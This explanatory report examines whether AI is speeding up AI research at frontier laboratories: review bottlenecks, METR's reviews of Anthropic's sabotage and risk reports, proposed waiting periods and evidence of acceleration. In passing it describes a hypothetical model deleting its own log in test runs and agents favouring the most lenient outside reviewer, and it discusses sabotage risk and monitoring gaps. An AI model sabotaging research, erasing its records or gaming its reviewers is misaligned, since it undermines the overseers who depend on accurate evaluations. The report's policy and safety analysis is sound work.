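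How much this slows AI research depends on how much of the work requires judgment about which directions to pursue. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It estimates that choosing directions makes up less than a tenth of the work. If the share were 5% and AI did everything else instantly, Amdahl's law would allow a 20-fold speed-up with people still choosing every direction. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that narrow goals such as efficiency can advance quickly this way, but they doubt that it will lead to explosive progress. The weakness of Anthropic's argument is that it counts the time people spend choosing but not the computing power that bad choices waste. A laboratory that picks twice as many dead ends wastes twice as much computing power, however quickly its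 agents write the code.

### Whether Claude would have taken a better next step

Anthropic has also tested its models' judgement on its own researchers' work. It looked at sessions from early 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session it found a moment when the researcher took a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

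Over 129 such moments, the judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

The difference between the two sets is largely a selection effect. Suppose a model and a researcher have equally good judgement, and the quality of their choices varies independently. The model would win 75% of the time against the worse half of the researcher's choices and 25% of the time against the better half, so neither figure shows who is better overall. With equal judgement, the two results would be equally far from 50%, but Anthropic's are 14 points above and about 30 points below. That suggests the researchers still choose better on the whole, though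 nobody knows how closely Anthropic's two sets match the better and worse halves of the researchers' decisions.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models were tested on the same moments. It is about twice the standard error, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation.

Using Claude as the judge causes two further problems. The judge had the outcome of the researcher's choice, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so almost any untested alternative looks attractive after a detour and almost none does after a success. Claude may also favour ideas that resemble its own. Kanke found that agents' rankings agreed more with those of judges from the same company than with those of judges from other companies. Anthropic ran the second test to check for such bias. The 20% result shows that the judge doesn't automatically side with Claude, but a milder preference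 could still account for some of the 64%.

Even so, a model that often suggests a better idea when a researcher is going astray is useful as a second opinion. The researcher would still find it hard to know when to take the advice. Anthropic identified the detours afterwards, and a researcher who could recognise one at the time would need the advice less.

### When code arrives faster than people can read it

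Where people still judge the work, it has to wait until they have time to review it. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's programs as in 2024. If that engineer used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code and still read at the same speed, reviewing would now take eight hours a day. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers have to read the extra code even if it adds little.

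A queue becomes slow well before reviewers run out of time. If changes arrive at random and take varying times to check, the average time from submission to approval is:

average time = 1 / (changes a reviewer can check per day − changes that arrive per day)

If a reviewer can check ten changes a day, approval takes a fifth of a day on average when five changes arrive daily, one day when nine arrive and two days when 9.5 arrive. If 12 arrive, the backlog grows by two changes a day, and the wait grows without limit. A laboratory may therefore notice little trouble while its agents double their output, then see waiting times rise sharply after a small further increase.

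By the same arithmetic, even modest help would be valuable. An automated reviewer that could settle a fifth of the changes by itself would reduce the human reviewer's load from 9.5 changes a day to 7.6, and the average time would fall from two days to less than half a day. But keeping up with eight times as much code would require the automated reviewer to settle seven out of eight changes.

Automatic tests cannot fully judge code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) found that on 18 tasks from real software projects, agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but that nobody could easily use as it was, because it lacked tests of its own or was badly formatted or hard to maintain. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026. Better code takes less time to review, but someone has to read it to find out that it is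 better. The volume of code at Anthropic keeps growing exponentially, according to thezvi in *AI #190*. A small team there took five months to build a replacement for GitHub, the service where most programmers store their code, to cope with this growth, so engineering could evidently remove the storage limit.

Anthropic reports that its staff, with Claude's help, now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so the queue includes more than code. Choosing among them takes the kind of judgement for which evidence of AI's ability is weakest.

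### What AI reviewers catch

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed code change before it is merged. The company ran this reviewer on older changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

All of those bugs had got past the company's checks at the time, so Claude can catch bugs that people miss. But a laboratory would need to know how many of the bugs caught by people Claude would have missed before letting it replace human reviewers, and the result doesn't show that. Anthropic also gives no figure for false alarms, which would send harmless changes back to human reviewers. The tool is clearly worthwhile as an addition to human review, but if the amount of code grows eightfold and the rate of serious bugs per line stays the same, catching a third of them would still leave more than five times as many incidents.

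People wrote much of the code in that analysis, whereas Claude now reviews mostly its own code and may overlook its own mistakes. If two reviewers each catch 90% of faults independently, one fault in a hundred gets past both. If they tend to miss the same faults, and the second catches only half of what the first missed, five in a hundred get past both.

A fresh copy of the same model can catch some faults that the original misses. In the shadow evaluations, the reviewing copy found faults in the papers that the writing copy had worked around for days, probably because the reviewing copy saw only the finished paper and was not committed to earlier decisions. It was still too lenient, mostly returning a "weak reject" for work that the human authors rejected outright. The agents also consulted outside AI reviewing tools and gave too much weight to the most lenient one, which had recommended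 accepting early drafts.

Models from different companies may share fewer blind spots, but they also disagree more about what is good. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five papers that AI agents wrote on questions they chose themselves. The project's AI reviewer gave all the papers 5 out of 5 for how easily a reader could verify the results. Two outside models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, worked only from the finished papers and web searches, and gave average scores of 4.3 and 2.8. Part of the difference may be due to access, since the project's reviewer had the full records and had read earlier drafts. Gemini gave one paper 6 out of 10 overall and recommended minor revisions, while Muse gave it 4 and recommended major revisions or rejection. A laboratory that gets two such verdicts needs a person to read the paper and decide between them.

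## How long safety review takes, and whether it should set the pace

When two AI reviewers disagree about a research paper, a laboratory can ask a person to decide, and it loses little if that person is slow or wrong. A mistake about whether a new model is safe can do far more harm, because people may start using the model at once and its successor may inherit the fault. A company in a hurry can drop safety review more easily than it can drop experiments, since an unreviewed model runs just as well as a reviewed one. Some people in the industry instead want safety review to set the pace for everything else.

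### From the training plan to the release

Suppose a large AI company is preparing its next model. The earliest check comes before the company commits its chips to a new round of training. There is no finished model to test yet, so the company mostly checks whether someone could steal the weights and whether the training data and practice tasks might teach unwanted behaviour. Before using major changes to its algorithms in training, Anthropic also assesses whether they are safe and easy to monitor, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

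This check can take weeks. In autumn 2026 Anthropic decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January, as Amodei explained in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic set that standard itself and will decide when it has met it.

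The next check comes after training, when staff want to use the new model. Even an unreleased model can do damage, for example by sabotaging the research it is helping with. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) first considers what people should expect before testing the model, based on how earlier models behaved, what the training rewarded and how hard it would be to produce a subtly misaligned model. It then covers tests for dangerous goals that the model pursues consistently and for bad behaviour that appears only in certain situations.

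Company staff do most of the safety review, sometimes with outside help. Anthropic (2025) gave the full text of a pilot report to METR and to an internal Stress-Testing Team. It also asked both to comment on the passages it planned to cut from the public version.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI, requires large developers to send the state a summary, by default every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law does not specify how long an assessment should take. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* At that rate, one summary could cover two or three models.

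Before a release, the company also has to consider whether people might use the model to do harm, such as planning a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* acknowledges that the major laboratories already test for such dangers and use outside testers, but doubts that failing the tests has any real consequences. A release can be delayed for months. According to *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a sceptical post on a personal blog, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June.

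Some models are never released. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release. A law that covered only releases would not apply to Model 2, even if it wrote most of its successor's code.

### The quick parts of a review and the slow ones

Automated tests are quick because thousands of copies of the model can take them at once. Investigating a strange result is slower. Suppose a model deletes its own log in three test runs out of 10,000. Someone has to read the three transcripts, guess the cause, design a test of that guess, and use the result to decide what to try next. Five rounds of this at two days each take ten days, even if the tests themselves take minutes. If engineers then retrain the model to remove the fault, the company has to repeat many of the tests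 because the earlier results came from the old version.

Automated tests can also miss a fault because nobody thought to look for it. Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company left them off for 133 million chats with contractors without anyone noticing. Running more tests on the model would not have helped, because the fault lay in where the company had switched the classifiers on.

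Outside review adds further delays. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety reports, beginning with *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026 it reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work (METR, 2026). Two more reviews cover parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report: *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026).

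| Report under review | Starting date | Review published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | 20 August 2025 (draft) | 28 October 2025 | 69 |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 (first version) | 12 March 2026 | 29 |
| August 2026 report, misalignment | 14 August 2026 (publication) | 20 October 2026 | 67 |
| August 2026 report, automated research | 14 August 2026 (publication) | 5 November 2026 | 83 |

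These figures include writing, waiting and the company's checks for confidential information, so they overstate the time spent on review. Jurkovic and colleagues based their work solely on Anthropic's report and call it relatively lightweight, yet it took 67 days to appear. The review of automated research took only 16 days longer, although it was part of an 11-week investigation with interviews and internal data. Better planning could probably remove much of the delay.

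Some of the delay comes from the reviewer and the company waiting for each other. METR reviewed the first version of the Opus 4.6 report, received a revised one on 3 March and published its reviews of both versions nine days later. But a reviewer can assess several companies at the same time. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI within one month.

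Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that each company decides what outsiders can see, and that this access falls far short of the independence bank examiners have. Anthropic had the right to veto Jurkovic and colleagues' review, though it made no redactions. It did redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Adding reviewers would have produced more opinions for someone to reconcile.

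Anthropic has since promised six METR employees "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. Evaluators who work inside the company can read the evidence during training, so they could finish much of the review by the time the model is complete. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that the laboratories are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Outside testers have also found gaps in how laboratories monitor their own agents, so even evaluators with full access might have incomplete records.

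### When models outgrow the tests

The easiest way to argue that a model is safe is to show that it can't do the dangerous thing. A model that fails most of the tasks in a test of AI research probably can't automate that research, and a reviewer can establish this in days. The argument stops working when the model passes nearly everything, because the test is then saturated and can no longer measure how capable the model is.

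Suppose a test has 50 tasks. One model fails one task in 50 on average, and a better one fails one in 200. The first model gets a perfect score 36% of the time and the second 78% of the time. The better model makes a quarter as many mistakes but is only about twice as likely to get a perfect score. An even better model could not score higher than that.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's 186-page report, explains that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated. Anthropic rated the risk as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before. Because it could not rely on a low test score, its rating depended heavily on how much AI had already sped up its research. Anthropic judged that AI had made this research significantly faster but not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

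A doubling matters because Anthropic set itself a rule with two conditions, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, overall progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, or Anthropic has to expect that it will be. Second, the acceleration has to be plausibly due to AI and not to more computing power or other inputs. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time both conditions are met, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

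METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true, since an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. The timing is more worrying, because if the models had crossed the threshold in July, the extra protection was due then. METR published its view 113 days later, when Anthropic had finished training two more models.

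The February report had a similar history. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version as a result, so the review had some effect. But the review came out on 8 May, more than two months after the end of February. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, adds that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have requested an external review of that report but had not.

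Harder tests would help, but they take time to make. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. One way to measure how hard a task is for people is to time experts doing it. Timing a task that takes an expert a month takes at least a month, however many experts attempt it at once. By then, a newer model may be able to do most of the tasks in the test.

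### A 60-day review in a faster cycle

Suppose a company spends 120 days developing each model and 60 days reviewing it, and does not use a model to build the next one until the review is finished. Each cycle takes 180 days. AI then makes development four times as fast, while the review still takes 60 days.

| | Original cycle | Development 4 times faster | Development 4 times faster, review halved |
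|---|---|---|---|
| Development (days) | 120 | 30 | 30 |
| Review (days) | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Whole cycle (days) | 180 | 90 | 60 |
| Review's share of the cycle | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| Speed-up from dropping the review | 1.5 times | 3 times | 2 times |

The cycle becomes only twice as fast, as Amdahl's law predicts. The company now completes about four models a year instead of two, but it would complete twelve without the review. Each day cut from the review also shortens the cycle by twice as large a percentage as before. The review itself has not changed, and it may be needed more than ever, but it now takes up about two-thirds of the cycle.

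The company could start work on the next model during the review, with the previous model's help. Its developers would then finish a model every 30 days, while a single review team could handle one every 60 days. After a year, half of the models would be waiting for review. A second team working from the start would prevent the backlog. But each model would still spend 60 days in review, and in that time the developers would finish two more that might have the same faults.

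### Why some people want review to set the pace

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes that development should go as fast as confidence in safety allows. Under that principle, the company in the example can shorten its cycle from 90 days to 60 only by making its review twice as fast and just as trustworthy, so it has a reason to improve the review instead of skipping it. Deciding how much confidence is enough is difficult, because a company that wants to move on is a poor judge of its own evidence.

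Amodei wants some of these decisions to be made by law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies should slow the improvement of AI's capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he hoped that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels would greatly reduce the danger.

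In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed this up with an outline for legislation. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the plan would apply only to companies that build the most advanced models. These companies would have to assess the risks every time they started to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Outside evaluators would work inside every company, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

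The part of the plan that bears most directly on self-improvement is a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote Amodei's description of it as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". (Control rods slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.)

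A compulsory wait also gives a company less reason to rush the review. If the company in the example has to wait 60 days anyway, finishing the review in 20 days doesn't get the model into research any sooner. The company would still have a reason to finish early if it wanted to sell the model, so the wait does more to prevent a rushed review before internal use than before release.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future models' capabilities. It has also delayed the full internal use of one model and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Even the quickest METR review in the table took 29 days, so an outside group working at that pace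 could not finish within 14 days. The 14-day wait would also miss a fault that takes 60 days to appear. A 90-day wait might catch it if people were using the model for other things in the meantime.

### How much time the delays would buy

Eli Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, uses a mathematical model to forecast when advanced AI will arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the model's forecast for each of Amodei's measures. The figures are medians of very wide ranges.

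| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the same model, the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect can be this small because only the training run stops. Researchers continue their experiments, and the postponed run can use what they discover in the meantime.

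The waiting periods lose some of their effect in a similar way. Suppose a new model makes research 1.2 times as fast as the old one did. During a 60-day wait, the company does as much research with the old model as it would have done in 50 days with the new one, so it loses only ten days. These losses add up over many generations. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. These results roughly agree with Lifland's figures but aren't independent support for them, because both come from the same model.

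A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year, well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. If each day of waiting added 2.1 days of delay, as in the 60-day case, a one-year delay would take a wait of about 174 days. The wait would probably need to be longer than that, because the longer of the two waits produced less delay per day. Lifland's estimate also generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei proposed it only for models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

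The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when he ought to stop the car. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of capability once full self-improvement begins. Even if all other research stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days.

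Lifland's two-to-three-day estimate doesn't account for what a company does with the time. Anthropic postponed the training run mainly to protect its weights better and to improve alignment. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. These measures could make the next model safer even if it arrived on the original date. The estimate is a good reason to doubt that the delay slows AI down much, but it does not show that the delay was useless.

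### Companies and countries that do not wait

A company that waits alone may fall behind. A letter signed by 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026, reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay can therefore erase much of a company's lead while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives, because its rivals and its own researchers keep working.

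A law would bind all the American companies at once, but not Chinese developers, who Amodei thinks are at most 6 to 12 months behind. If the Chinese developers were not slowed, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up about 30% to 80% of that lead. They might lose some time too, because they partly learn from American models. Amodei would also protect the lead by limiting chip exports and improving defences against model theft. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead could last. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China.

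Other critics think Amodei's plan would serve Anthropic. In October 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Albergotti responded that people like Clark and Amodei sincerely believe what they say. Axios reported in December 2026 that Sacks had made the same charge against the November plan.

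A rule can favour a company whose leaders honestly think the rule is necessary, so it is more useful to ask whom the rule would burden than whether they are sincere. Amodei's plan would exempt smaller companies, and the waiting period would fall hardest on whichever company had the strongest new model, which is often Anthropic. But mandatory audits and evaluators, which a large company can easily afford, could hold back a challenger that was just reaching the frontier. Sacks's charge is therefore weak against the waiting period and stronger against the rest of the plan.

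American companies would run into legal trouble if they agreed on a common pace. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement to hold back better models could look very much like that. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A company can still choose to wait on its own, as Anthropic has. A law requiring them all to wait would remove most of the legal problem, because the companies would not need an agreement.

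### Whether anyone could check

The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. The company also decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from its 14-day wait. But Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the documents for its stock market listing, where a false statement could have legal consequences, so the post accepts that the company probably did postpone something. Evaluators inside the company could confirm the dates, but they would have more trouble deciding whether an experiment was meant to improve safety or capabilities, because many experiments do both.

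Amodei would also have regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety. This comes closer to Pachocki's principle than a fixed wait does, but it is harder to apply. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that a mature understanding of AI's risks could easily take decades. He suggested that companies start with rough commitments and revise them often. Lifland doubts that such immature evidence is a good basis for setting the pace now, and would limit the computing power that companies can spend on AI research.

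A company can also easily write an assessment without changing what it does. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and follows a separate policy in practice. A fixed wait between finishing training a model and starting to use it is cruder than a judgement about safety, but an inspector only has to check those two dates. It therefore seems a sensible first step while the science of risk assessment is immature, provided someone other than the company checks the dates.

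In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend preparing for a slowdown without starting one yet. If automated AI research passed a danger threshold, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. They are not sure that slowing down would do more good than harm, especially if governments write the rules badly. They also want to avoid rules that put the more cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage. That is a fair objection to any delay that only one company observes.

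Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who works at OpenAI, thinks people in this debate confuse two kinds of self-improvement. In weak recursion, a technology helps people make more and better versions of itself, as when railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. Ball would outlaw strong recursion that lacks effective human control, and he supports outside evaluators and audits, but he sees almost no evidence that strong recursion is happening. He opposes a ban on weak recursion, which has driven much of human progress and is something every frontier company relies on for its safety research.

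This is a strong argument against banning the use of AI in AI research, but a weaker one against a waiting period. Amodei makes much the same distinction, and his waiting period would let the company use its older models for anything and its newest one for safety work. Even weak recursion can produce models faster than reviewers can assess them. In the 60-day example, the developer finishes two new models while reviewers are working on one, even if people direct every step of the development.

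## What progress inside the laboratories shows so far

If AI is speeding up the improvement cycle, a company's models should be getting better faster than they used to. Outsiders see only part of this, because a company may use its strongest models internally for months before anyone else can use them. In autumn 2026, METR published the results of a long review of Anthropic's internal records, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported on their own research.

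### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). thezvi quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys and spending on agents. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

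Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR had not expected a marked acceleration. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, explains that research gets harder as it advances and that progress depends partly on ever larger amounts of computing, so a marked acceleration would have required some other input to grow remarkably fast.

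The best public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind gives each benchmark a difficulty and each model a capability, and chooses the values that best fit all the scores at once. It assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (capability − difficulty)))

Here k is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. If k is 1, one more unit of capability raises the score to 73%. Going from 95% to 98% also takes almost one unit, so those three percentage points count nearly as much as the 23 between 50% and 73%. Because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, a few faulty questions could noticeably change a new model's place on the index.

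Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Capability has no natural unit, so recent models seem to have improved more if an analyst assumes that the hardest tasks are spread further apart.

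The estimate also depends on which models are included. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's technical document on Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR adds newer models that the company has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. An understated starting rate would make the later rise look larger. If Anthropic's true rate before October 2025 was 20% higher than it appeared, the 1.9 falls to about 1.6.

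AECI mostly measures performance on tasks that a computer or a simple answer key can mark. Agents can try thousands of variants on these tasks and keep the best, so a doubling on them may overstate progress on open-ended work. METR acknowledges this, but also notes that AI's real-world effects have sometimes grown faster than the index.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

AI progress can speed up without self-improvement. Epoch AI found that the best score on its original index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, around when laboratories turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures show strong evidence of acceleration, driven by those models. One new way of training can evidently almost double the pace. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so nearly all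 of it falls after the April 2024 speedup, and the latest acceleration is in addition to that speedup.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the latest acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be roughly 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

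Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, notes that Anthropic redacted its reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so the 80% is an informed opinion that outsiders cannot check. Ruling out faster growth in training compute also does not rule out faster growth in experiment compute. A laboratory could keep its largest training runs on their old schedule and still learn faster by running more small experiments.

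METR also considered whether limits on algorithmic improvement, training compute, experiment compute or data might stop further progress. It saw no evidence that any of them would be a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. thezvi's summary that there are "no clear bottlenecks in the way" is too strong. A shortage of chips could also halve the speed of research without stopping progress.

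That list does not include evaluators, physical testing or safety review. Physical tests would hardly affect an index built from tasks that computers can run. METR addresses evaluators indirectly, by warning about saturated benchmarks and easily checked tasks. METR also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between improving capabilities and making models safe, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The assessment therefore does not measure whether safety work is keeping up with capabilities.

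### What outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, but the public version leaves out most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can see that benchmark scores rose faster, but they cannot check whether Anthropic's algorithms also improved faster or how close the company is to running short of any resource.

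Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a good reason not to publish the details, but it doesn't justify showing them to only one outside group. thezvi suggests that Congress ask for the full report.

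Readers might also doubt METR's independence. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose access later by criticising redactions. It still criticised them, and it found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Both actions make it less likely that METR was trying to please Anthropic.

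### Why a twelvefold gain for a worker can be a twofold gain for the company

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji on how much AI helped them. In October, those with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

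METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. It had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Measured gains have been much smaller. In a METR (2026) trial with open-source developers, tasks took about 18% less time with late-2025 AI tools for developers who had been in an earlier trial, and 4% less for new recruits. Neither result was clearly different from zero. The true gains may be much larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to drop out of the comparison.

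Outsiders also doubted earlier reports from Anthropic. In April, the company said that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called one reading of this claim very unlikely, namely that AI was as valuable to the company as having every technical employee work four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before the Mythos announcement, estimated the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.6 times.

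Even if the 12-fold figure is right, the company would not improve its models 12 times as fast, partly because some of the extra work is worth less than the old work. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. If they used to pick the most promising ideas first, the additional ones are less promising on average. Experiments also still take time to run, so a researcher who can set one up in an afternoon may wait just as long as before for the result.

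Cotra works backwards from the company's gain to the gain each researcher would need. Models improve because laboratories find better methods and train with more computing power. If both used to contribute equally and only the methods now improve faster, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, since (3 + 1)/2 = 2. If methods used to contribute two thirds of progress, they need to improve only 2.5 times as fast.

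Cotra assumes that thinking and experiments matter about equally in finding better methods, and that progress grows with the square root of each. Tripling the speed of progress on methods without extra experiments therefore takes nine times as much thinking. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required gain in thinking rises over time. Cotra estimates a gain of about 10 times for each researcher but calls the number very uncertain. It is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported.

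That match is little evidence of how far the process can go. Cotra's square root is the r = 0 case of Davidson's formula, where neither experiments nor thinking sets a ceiling. The table shows the effect of 12 times as much thinking for other values of r, assuming that methods and computing power previously contributed equally to progress, experiment compute stays the same and ideas get no harder to find.

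| r | Progress on methods | Overall progress | Highest possible overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 times as fast | 2.2 times as fast | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 16.5 |
| −0.4 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

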